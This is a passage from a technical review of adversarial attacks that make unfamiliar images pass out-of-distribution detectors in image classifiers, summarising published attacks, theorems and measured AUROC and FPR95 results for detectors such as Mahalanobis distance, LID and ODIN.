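Ray (2026) reports the opposite effect in *Don't Collapse Your Features*. Adding a loss that pulls features towards their class centres lowered the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-based detector on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters squeeze the margins between classes and distort the covariance. The difference is small, and part of the detector had trained on images from SVHN, one of the test datasets, so this is weak evidence against Harun and colleagues' finding.

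Neither their main experiments nor Ray's comparisons include attacks. No published experiment appears to vary the strength of neural collapse and measure how often OOD→ID attacks succeed. Such an experiment would need to reset the threshold for each network so that every detector accepts the same share of clean ID images, and to attack each detector's own score. It would also need to track L and D, since a training method that tightens the clusters may change both.

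## How earlier feature-distance detectors were broken

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers built many detectors from the same quantities that novelty detectors use, such as distances, densities and principal components of hidden features. They designed most of these detectors to catch attacked ID images rather than novel inputs. In the usual test, an attacker alters a familiar image until the classifier mislabels it, and the detector should reject the altered image.

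The older attacks had to make the classifier mislabel an image as well as make the detector accept it, so in this respect they solved a harder problem than most OOD→ID attacks do. But they started from familiar images, and the network may respond differently to changes in unfamiliar ones.

### Kernel density and principal components

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the detector's parameters. Their attack looks for the smallest successful change by solving

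$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$$

where ℓ falls as the logit of a chosen wrong class overtakes the others. The attacker can require this logit to win narrowly or by a wide margin. To target a detector as well, the attacker adds a term for the detector's score. With full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten.

One of the ten, by Feinman and colleagues, estimates how densely training features surround an image's last-layer features. If the classifier predicts class t, and $X_t$ is the set of training images in that class, the density is

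$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The detector rejects images with low density. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density than the original.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reported a much better AUROC for kernel density on CIFAR-10, 91.35% against a similar attack. They used a different network and trained a small classifier on the densities of clean and attacked images. Such a classifier can learn to flag unusually high density, which may explain part of the difference.

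On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the detector did catch ordinary attacks. Carlini and Wagner therefore added the penalty

$$\ell_K(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - \kappa,\ 0\big)$$

and set κ to the median of $-\log K$ on the training images. The penalty disappears once the attacked image has a higher density than half of the training images. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then used it as the starting point for fooling both the classifier and the detector.

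The detector missed the attack's images, but the average Euclidean change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. The attack needed only 100 randomly chosen training images to estimate the density. It worked equally well when the attacker had 5% of the training data and the defender had the other 95%.

This attack carries over naturally to OOD images, because the gradient of the log density with respect to the features is

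$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\sum_{s} a_s h(s) - h(x)\Big)$$

where the weights $a_s$ add up to 1 and are largest for the closest training features. The gradient pulls the features towards a weighted average of familiar ones, whatever the image shows. With a wide kernel, this average is close to the class mean.

Another of the ten detectors, by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, applies principal component analysis to the outputs of the network's convolutional layers. A chain of simple classifiers examines these components, and the detector accepts an image only if every classifier does. The original paper reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacked ImageNet images with no false alarms.

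Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the same design on images from their own attack, which did not target the detector. The first classifier in the chain caught 62% of attacked images on MNIST with a false alarm rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate of 40%. The whole chain wrongly rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The detector failed against a stronger ordinary attack on smaller datasets, which gives little information about how it would fare against an attacker who targets its components.

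A third detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is more like a residual score, although it uses raw pixels instead of features. It rejects images with unusually large weight on the later principal components, which carry little of the variation in clean images. The signal was real on MNIST, but only because ordinary attacks slightly brighten the borders of the digit images, which are almost always black. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. An attacker can also restrict the changes to the leading components, which leaves the later ones unchanged.

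That last attack works because a familiar image already has normal later components, so the attacker only has to avoid disturbing them. An OOD image may start with a large residual, which the attacker would have to shrink.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues built their own detector on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an existing measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point, in this case an image's features. If $r_i$ is the distance to the i-th of the k nearest neighbours, they estimate it as

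$$\text{LID} \approx \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is about 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 7.1. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, which tends to happen around a point off the surface the data occupy. It depends only on the ratios between the distances, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged.

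The detector computes the LID at every layer, using small random batches of training images, and feeds the results to a logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and attacked images. Against the strongest attack that Ma and colleagues tried, it reached an AUROC of 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 99.24% on MNIST.

Ma and colleagues also tried to fool their LID detector by adding the LID to the attack's objective. The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images when the detector used one layer, and on every image when it used all layers. But they say their main goal was to characterise attacked images and that they did not intend LID as a pure defence.

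Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain why the attack failed. The LID's gradient is computed from the image's current neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image, so it is a poor guide to where the LID will be low. They also point out that the attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change an image, so a success rate below 100% suggests that the search got stuck, not that a successful change was impossible.

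Their own attack did not use the LID and only required the wrong class to win by a wide margin. With a budget of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 4/255), accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of clean ones.

The high LID that Ma and colleagues measured therefore probably arose because the attacks stopped close to the decision boundary. An attacker trying to make an OOD input look ID could push one logit up in the same way, although Athalye and colleagues attacked only ID images. This case is a reason to distrust a failed gradient attack as evidence that a nearest-neighbour score is robust, unless someone has also tried a simpler target, such as the features of a single stored image.

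*GradID* (2025) also uses intrinsic dimension, but measures it on the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It predicts that attacked images have a lower dimension than natural ones, the opposite of the earlier pattern.

### Deep nearest neighbours

Deep k-nearest neighbours, by Papernot and McDaniel, finds an image's closest training images at several layers of a network and predicts the class most of them belong to. It also gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low if more neighbours belong to other classes than is usual for a held-out set of familiar images.

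Papernot and McDaniel tried an attack that matched an image's first-layer features to those of an image from another class, hoping that the later layers' features would then match too, but it had little success. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that this goal was stricter than necessary, because the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class, not a match to a particular image.

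Counting neighbours has no useful gradient, because a training image is either among the k nearest or not. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this hard cut-off with a smooth S-shaped function S of the distance, and minimised

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j} w_i\, S\big(\lVert f_j(x_i)-f_j(x+\delta)\rVert_2-\eta_j\big)$$

Here $f_j$ is the output of layer j, and $\eta_j$ is the typical distance from a training image to its k-th neighbour at that layer. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if training image $x_i$ belongs to the wrong class the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. A wrong-class image stops adding to the total once it is well inside the cut-off, so the attacker has no reason to move the input closer to it.

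On MNIST, with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the older attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 88.91%. The new attack reduced it to 17.44%. With a budget of 0.3, the new attack reduced it to zero. These budgets are large, equivalent to 51 and about 77 of 255 brightness levels, and a few of the altered digits look ambiguous to people.

The attack did less damage to the credibility score. Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 would still catch 72% of the successful attacks at the smaller budget and 57% at the larger one, but it would lower accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST.

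For OOD images, these rejection rates matter more than the loss of accuracy, because an OOD→ID attacker has to pass the credibility test. Sitawarin and Wagner did not design their attack to raise credibility, but they suggest several simple changes that might do so. When they allowed larger Euclidean changes, the average credibility of successful attacks rose from 0.05 to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean images. This suggests but does not establish that an attacker can defeat the credibility score, and the evidence comes from one easy dataset.

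### Copying the features of a natural image

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with some test against an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. One was Pang and colleagues' defence with fixed class centres, described earlier, which was a classifier without a detector. In two other cases, they defeated a detector by crafting inputs that made the network compute values similar to those for a natural image.

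The first detector, which Hosseini and colleagues had also attacked, compares an image's logits with and without added noise. It rejects the image if noise shrinks the predicted class's lead over some other class by an unusual amount. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks fail this test for two reasons. PGD makes the wrong class win by an abnormally large margin, and noise removes much of that margin. Attacks that minimize the change to the image stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label. An image could pass if its confidence and stability were both ordinary.

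They therefore picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\lVert l(x') - l(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

where l(x) is the vector of logits. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the same objective over random noise during the attack, the detector caught none.

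The second detector was part of a classifier that combined three networks, random sampling and a four-term score. It rejected images with unusual class probabilities. Trying to reduce the detector's statistic directly was slow and did not work. But on CIFAR-10, the whole system took as input the features of a pretrained VGG network. When Tramèr and colleagues matched those features to those of a natural image from another class, every attack fooled both the classifier and the detector.

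This attack puts the feature-matching argument into practice. Both images came from known classes, though, so the test doesn't show how closely an attacker could match features when starting from an OOD image. Tramèr and colleagues also note that earlier work found logits hard to match on adversarially trained networks, so the attack would probably be weaker against those networks.

### Matching every layer at once

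Matching one layer is not enough against detectors that examine several. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA), designed to beat detectors that test whether a whole set of images comes from the same distribution as natural ones.

A test on a group of images can catch attacks that pass a test on single images. For example, if an attacker moved the features of a hundred images exactly to a class mean, each image would have a perfect distance score, but the features would be far more alike than those of natural images. To pass the group test, the attacker has to match the spread of natural features as well as their mean.

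SIA measures the difference between two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For sets X and Y and a similarity function k that falls with the distance between two feature vectors, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

It compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between them, and it is zero when the distributions match. The attack alters a batch of images together. It minimises

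$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\,X_0+\Delta) + \sum_j L(x_j+\delta_j,\,t_j)$$

where $X_0$ is the batch, Δ is the set of changes $\delta_j$ to its images and $X_g$ is a set of natural images. The first sum covers all N layers. The second is the ordinary loss for giving each image its target label $t_j$, and γ sets the balance between the two.

Kaya and colleagues first applied the discrepancy term to one layer at a time, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). When they matched only the last hidden layer, a strong detector that uses that layer almost never detected a set of 100 attacked images, although it had detected every set of 50 ordinary PGD images. Tests on earlier layers, up to the 14th, still detected between 80% and 100% of the attacked sets. When they matched only the 5th layer, a test on that layer detected just 3% of the sets, but a test on the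 14th layer still detected all of them.

An exact match at the 5th layer would have produced an exact match at the 14th, but this match was approximate, and later layers can magnify the remaining differences. The labelling loss also pushes the later features towards the wrong class, and nothing keeps them looking natural.

When an attack copied a single natural image at every layer, as Sabour and colleagues' does, the layerwise tests still had an average detection rate of 78%, and the best of them caught every set. Kaya and colleagues found that two images that are close at one layer may be far apart at another. They ranked natural images of horses by their distance from an image of a ship, and repeated this for many ships. The average correlation between rankings was 0.77 for the 2nd and 5th layers, but only 0.16 for the 2nd and 14th.

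SIA avoids this difficulty because an attacked image can resemble different natural images at different layers. With all layers included and γ set to 32, 97% of the attacks produced the intended label, and no layer's test detected more than 3% of the sets. Raising γ to 128 made the images slightly harder to detect but reduced the success rate to 58%.

The same images also fooled detectors that judge one image at a time, without any changes to the attack. The table gives each detector's false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. A detector that guessed at random would have a false positive rate of 95%.

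| Detector | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density in the last hidden layer | 40% | 95% |
| Gaussian mixture for each class | 34% | 92% |
| Change in logits under noise | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours at several layers | 83% | 90% |

The Gaussian mixture is the most similar of these to the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour detector was already weak against PGD, so its result adds little.

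Kaya and colleagues also ran a direct OOD→ID attack on ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large activations in the last hidden layer and then computes a familiarity score from the logits. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, ReAct's FPR95 was 19% before the attack. They altered the SVHN images to make their features match those of CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. This raised FPR95 to 95%, which is no better than chance.

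Among these cases, this is the best evidence that the older attacks also work against novelty detectors, and the attack used an unusually small budget. However, ReAct's score is not a distance, and the test covered only one network and one pair of datasets.

The match is also imperfect. The strongest set-based detector caught SIA 78% of the time when it had 1,000 attacked images to tune the test and another 1,000 to run it on. Attacks built on one network and used against another were easier to catch. Between two ResNet-50 networks, 46% still changed the label, but a test on the most revealing layer detected 84% of sets of 100 images. A novelty detector that judges images one at a time can't use this evidence, because it comes from comparing sets of images.

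### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detecting attacked ID images. He proves that anyone with a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier that withstands changes half as large.

In this theorem, a detector is a function f that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust at radius ε on an image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

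1. It labels the clean image x correctly.
2. It either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of x.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The classifier runs the detector on an input $\hat x$ and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label, or outputs a guess if there is none.

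Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct by the second condition. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

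The detector accepts $x'$, which is within ε of x, so the label of $x'$ must also be correct. The classifier is therefore robust at radius ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at radius ε. If the detector fails on 10% of images at 8/255, the classifier fails on at most 10% at 4/255.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender writes each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

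The result also holds in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

### A plausibility test for detection claims

The constructed classifier can't be used in practice, because no efficient method can search every input within a given distance of an image, but it helps check published results. If a detector's claimed performance implies a classifier far better than any researchers have built, then either the detector is a breakthrough in classification or the claim is wrong.

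Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art at the time. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, he subtracted the sum of the rates for false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100%, which tends to understate the paper's claim. The table shows five of the detectors. Budgets written as fractions limit the change to each pixel value, and the others limit the Euclidean length of the change.

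| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours at several layers | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Change in logits under noise | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

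These gaps arose mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. The nearest-neighbour detector did face an adaptive attack, but apparently a weak one. It was also tested on MNIST with a Euclidean budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could simply replace one digit with another.

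Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. The noise detector's claim was modest enough to be plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The check also depends on the unproven assumption that slow classifiers can't be much more robust than fast ones, because the theorem implies a slow classifier. Tramèr argues that extra computation is unlikely to make the claims true, because the main limit seems to be data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can produce a network that withstands attacks on all of its training images but fails on many new ones, and using more computation to label each image would not obviously help.

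Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one detector had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, to 16/255 for the detector and 8/255 for the classifier, the figures were 32% and 33%. Tramèr cautions that the comparison means less here, since a slow search could in principle guarantee robustness on more images than current methods do.

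### Why the theorem does not settle OOD detection

Both conditions in the theorem concern labelled images from the known classes. A robust classifier that never rejects an input can satisfy them while accepting every image from unknown classes. Robustness in Tramèr's sense therefore doesn't imply robustness to OOD→ID attacks.

Robustness to OOD→ID attacks also doesn't imply robust classification of the known classes. A detector might reject every SVHN house number, however an attacker altered the images within the budget, and still not help tell an attacked cat from an attacked dog. Comparing a strong claim about OOD→ID attacks with the best classifier at half the budget is therefore not a valid test of that claim.

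A closer comparison treats "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as two classes. A detector that withstands attacks on both ID and OOD images at radius ε is then already a robust two-class classifier at the same radius, with no need to search or to halve the attack budget. How hard it is to build one depends on the images. Telling huskies from wolves under attack is probably about as hard as telling two dog breeds apart, while telling animals from house numbers may be much easier.

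The theorem does apply to a novelty detector if its developers also claim it rejects attacked ID images, as Lee and colleagues did for the Mahalanobis score. The implausible figure in the table concerns that claim, and the score's performance on attacked OOD images requires a separate test.

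## How far present detectors fall under attack

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (May 2026) measures OOD→ID attacks on undefended detectors as a baseline for its own defence. In an undefended detector, neither the network nor the score has been changed to resist an attacker. The attack ran PGD on the detector's score for 40 steps and altered only the OOD images. Each result is an average over three trained copies of a ResNet-18 and six OOD datasets, which range from photographs of unfamiliar objects to handwritten digits.

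### From 2/255 to 8/255

The tests cover fDBD, softmax confidence and three other scores computed from the network's outputs. The energy score is $\log\sum_c e^{l_c}$, also the first term of ViM. GEN uses a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities. ODIN changes each image slightly to raise its softmax confidence, then scores it using a flattened softmax. The table gives the AUROC under attack.

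| Score | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.81% | 25.06% | 3.76% | 43.06% | 21.83% | 5.73% |
| Energy | 55.20% | 22.85% | 3.24% | 47.35% | 22.73% | 5.23% |
| GEN | 56.93% | 24.07% | 3.51% | 47.02% | 23.29% | 5.87% |
| ODIN | 52.57% | 25.85% | 5.62% | 52.81% | 31.36% | 10.90% |
| fDBD | 69.51% | 43.52% | 17.86% | 51.21% | 30.40% | 11.02% |

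For comparison, a lightly smoothed version of GEN had an AUROC of 91% on unattacked images with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Changing each pixel value by two brightness levels, which nobody would notice, brings most of these scores close to chance.

fDBD is the only score in the table based on feature geometry, and on CIFAR-10 it declines more slowly than the rest. Drawing straight lines between the measured budgets, softmax confidence reaches 50% at about 2.5/255 and fDBD at about 3.5/255. The attacker therefore needs roughly one more brightness level to do the same damage. On CIFAR-100, fDBD's lead over softmax confidence at 8/255 shrinks from 14 points to 5.

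fDBD probably leads because it divides by the distance from the training mean. An attacker can raise softmax confidence or energy by lengthening the feature vector, which widens the gaps between the logits. In a collapsed network, lengthening the centred feature leaves fDBD almost unchanged, so the attacker has to turn the feature towards a class instead. The attack may also have been less effective against fDBD because the score's formula changes whenever the predicted class changes, which makes its gradient less reliable.

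PRO, a detector that takes several steps to lower each image's score before recording it, adds little protection. Applying it to fDBD raised the AUROC under attack at 8/255 from 17.86% to 19.62% on CIFAR-10 but lowered the AUROC from 11.02% to 9.31% on CIFAR-100.

The paper also reports results for the ID→OOD attack, which makes in-distribution images look unfamiliar and is supposedly easier. On CIFAR-10, this attack did less damage to all five scores than making OOD images look familiar. At 8/255, it left softmax confidence with an AUROC of 27.89% and fDBD with 35.54%. On CIFAR-100, it did more damage than the reverse attack to energy, GEN and ODIN, and the two attacks had almost the same effect on fDBD. Which attack is easier therefore depends on the score and the training data.

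### What an AUROC near zero means

At an AUROC of 3.76%, an attacked OOD image looks more familiar than a clean ID image about 96 times in 100.

AUROC can fall below 50% because PGD keeps raising an image's score after it has passed the threshold. Suppose ID images score between 10 and 20 and the threshold is 11. If the attack pushes every OOD image to 25, the AUROC is 0%. If the attacker stops at 15, the AUROC is around 50%, but the detector still accepts every OOD image. Rejecting inputs with unusually high scores would catch the first attack but miss the second, so an inverted ranking is of little use to the defender.

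FPR95 is a better guide than AUROC to how many attacked images the detector accepts. For fDBD on CIFAR-10, it was 78.99% at 2/255, 96.00% at 4/255 and 99.64% at 8/255. Between the last two budgets, AUROC fell by 26 points but FPR95 rose by less than 4, because the detector already accepted nearly all attacked images at 4/255. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, so by this measure fDBD was already no better than chance at that budget.

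The detector fails on all six datasets, because the average FPR95 can be 99.64% only if it is at least 97.8% on each one.

### Measurements from 2019 and 2020

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested ODIN on a DenseNet (another type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 100 steps and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The table shows the share of attacked OOD images that ODIN accepted.

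| Starting images | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| VOC12 (photographs of everyday objects) | 74.4% | 97.4% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% |

In the 2026 tests, ODIN accepted 99.98% of attacked images at 8/255. These tests used different networks and datasets from those of Sehwag and colleagues, and also a different attack. Sehwag and colleagues pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class, although ODIN accepts an image that confidently matches any class. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out in *HALO* that a strong attack has to be adapted to the detector's method.

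The result for random noise depended on the network. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced the DenseNet with a wide residual network, ODIN accepted nearly all of the attacked noise.

Sehwag and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to give flat probabilities to artificial outliers. It accepted at most 47.5% of attacked images at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The share stayed well short of 100% even when they removed the budget, which suggests that the attack's search got stuck. They suspected that the network's gradients were uninformative, so this result is not good evidence of robustness.

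Chen and colleagues also tested a DenseNet, but with a much smaller budget of 1/255 and only ten steps. Because they attacked both ID and OOD images, their results can't be compared directly with those above. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the average AUROC over six OOD datasets fell from 91.61% to 10.34% for softmax confidence, from 93.92% to 28.45% for ODIN, and from 88.53% to 32.54% for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector.

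Their results on German traffic signs are much better by AUROC, which fell only from 98.29% to 70.45% for the Mahalanobis detector, but that detector's FPR95 rose from 1.31% to 100%. The attack lowered some traffic signs' scores so much that a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the attacked signs also accepted every attacked OOD image.

### Fort's tests of Mahalanobis distance

Fort tested a large vision transformer pretrained on a much bigger image collection. On clean images, it was among the best models for telling CIFAR-100 (the ID data) from CIFAR-10. He altered 128 CIFAR-10 images by following the sign of the score's gradient for 30 steps, and measured the AUROC when the largest pixel change was 1/255.

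| Score | Before | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Softmax confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% |

With 128 attacked images, the standard error of each AUROC under attack is at most about 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between the two Mahalanobis scores. The attack could have lowered the AUROC further if it had kept optimising within the budget. Each step changed a pixel value by 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the largest change reached 1/255 after about 13 steps.

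The relative score's formula probably explains its advantage. Directions in which the classes don't differ roughly cancel, so an attacker gains little by shrinking the feature's deviation along them and has to change the feature along the directions that separate the classes.

The CLIP detector that Fort tested did worse than any of these scores. It compares how well an image matches the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes. Even with the unfamiliar names, which most detectors lack, its AUROC fell from 94.68% to below 10% at the same budget.

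#### Image size

Fort's transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the 32 by 32 CIFAR images have to be enlarged. In the main experiment, he attacked the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many pixel values. When he attacked the small image before enlarging it, the AUROC at 1/255 was 93.11% for Mahalanobis distance and 90.13% for the relative version.

An attacker who changes the small image can't adjust neighbouring pixels in the enlarged image independently. If brightening one pixel raises the score and brightening the next lowers it, the two effects partly cancel. The relative score also lost its lead, but the difference is only 3 points and the test used just 32 attacked images.

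How these numbers apply to a real system depends on the size of the images it accepts. The attack is harder if the system accepts only small images and enlarges them itself. Most modern systems accept large images, which give the attacker more values to change.

#### Two networks instead of one

Fort also averaged the scores of two transformers, one with a convolutional network as its first stage. Both took 224-by-224-pixel images. He attacked the average directly, which assumes an attacker who knows both networks.

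| Score at 1/255 | First network | Second network | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 56.14% | 54.94% | 68.67% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 69.82% | 68.53% | 78.64% |

Averaging the two networks' scores added about 9 to 13 points. An attack then has to raise both scores with the same pixel changes, and the changes that work best against one network are not the best against the other. But even the strongest combination lost 19 points to a change of one brightness level. The average did better than either network at every perturbation size tested, but the attack's 30 steps could change a pixel value by at most about 2.3/255, so the advantage might still disappear at 8/255.

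### Why the ranking changes

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked both Mahalanobis scores on a vision transformer. The relative score did slightly worse than the ordinary one when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and only the OOD images were attacked. The table shows the AUROC before and after each attack for their results and Fort's.

| Study | ID data | OOD data | Budget | Steps | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
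|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 30 | 97.98% → 41.33% | 97.11% → 71.84% |
| Fort | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 1/255 | 30 | 99.40% → 34.47% | 97.19% → 43.22% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Eight datasets | 8/255 | 10 | 99.5% → 49.5% | 95.1% → 44.6% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Eight datasets | 8/255 | 10 | 95.1% → 27.9% | 91.5% → 36.1% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | TinyImageNet | Seven datasets | 4/255 | 100 | 95.4% → 20.8% | 93.4% → 25.0% |

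The relative score does better in every row except CIFAR-10. The larger budget and smaller number of steps can't explain the exception on their own, because the same attack preserved Fort's order on CIFAR-100. Fort's 30-point gap is also the outlier, since the relative score leads by 4 to 9 points in the other three rows where it does better.

The number of classes may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this explanation. The relative score resists attack by ignoring directions that don't separate the classes. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions and 100 class means in at most 99, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 may have fewer directions to deal with.

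The relative score also started from a lower AUROC on CIFAR-10, and both scores lost about 50 points. One of the eight OOD datasets consists of bird photographs, and "bird" is a CIFAR-10 class. On that dataset, the relative score's AUROC was only 76.0% before the attack and 23.5% after it. Without that dataset, the relative score's average under attack would be 47.7%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the ordinary score, which may also have had a low AUROC on the bird photographs.

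The attack on CIFAR-10 was probably too weak to rank the two detectors reliably. It left Mahalanobis distance with a higher AUROC than Fort's attack did, despite having eight times the perturbation budget. Each of its ten steps moved a pixel value by two brightness levels, about 26 times as far as one of Fort's steps, and such coarse steps can overshoot. Azizmalayeri and colleagues checked that adding steps no longer changed their results, but only for defended models. More steps might lower both detectors' AUROCs, and not necessarily by the same amount.

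The networks may also differ in ways that affect the two scores differently. Müller and Hein found that feature norms differ between models. Their finding concerns unattacked images, but it is a reason not to expect a ranking from one network to hold on another.

The same tests included two detectors that don't use Mahalanobis distance. OpenMax, which works on the logits, fell from 98.4% to 29.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.5% to 3.1% on TinyImageNet. OpenGAN trains a second network to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.1% to 42.5% when that network used features, and from 81.8% to 0.8% when it used raw pixels.

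### Attackers without access to the network

In all the results so far, the attacker can compute gradients through the network. An attacker without this access can build the image on another network and hope it also works on the target, or send many queries to the target and estimate the gradient from its outputs.

Sehwag and colleagues used queries to attack Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service. They started with 30 images of digits, clothing and random noise, all of which the service classified as safe. They could get every image assigned to any of the four other categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs", with an average of 3,000 queries. The service reports its confidence in each category, which makes the gradient easier to estimate. It is a classifier with no known novelty detector, so the experiment shows that the search works on unfamiliar images, but not that it would get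 past a feature-geometry score.

Evidence on transfer is just as indirect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues built attacks on undefended models but tested their transfer only to their own defended detector. *HALO* and the 2026 smoothing paper also report transfer tests on their own defences. Inkawhich and colleagues came closest to testing an undefended detector when they transferred images between CLIP models, but those images began as noise rather than as photographs of real objects.

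Borji measured how often his heavily altered images transferred between classifiers. A second type of network gave the original label to 50% of the CIFAR-10 images he built on a ResNet-18. Between two networks trained on ImageNet, the share was 10% at a moderate distance and zero at the largest distance. Such large changes seem to exploit quirks of one network, but small changes to OOD images might transfer better or worse.

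### Scores nobody has attacked

No published work appears to test NECO or ViM against an adaptive OOD→ID attack, even though both depend directly on the geometry that neural collapse describes. None of the studies above tests EPA, NCI, the plain residual or the feature norm either. Lorenz and colleagues included ViM and nearest neighbours, but attacked only the classifier.

The results for energy don't carry over directly to ViM, which subtracts a scaled residual from the energy score. Suppose an OOD image's largest logit is 6, well above the others, and its scaled residual is 14. Its energy score is then about 6, and its ViM score is about 6 − 14 = −8. If the attacker doubles the length of the feature vector, measured from ViM's own origin, both the logit and the residual double. The energy score rises to about 12, but the ViM score falls to about −16. An attack designed for energy could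 therefore make the image look less familiar to ViM. An adaptive attack would also have to shrink the residual.

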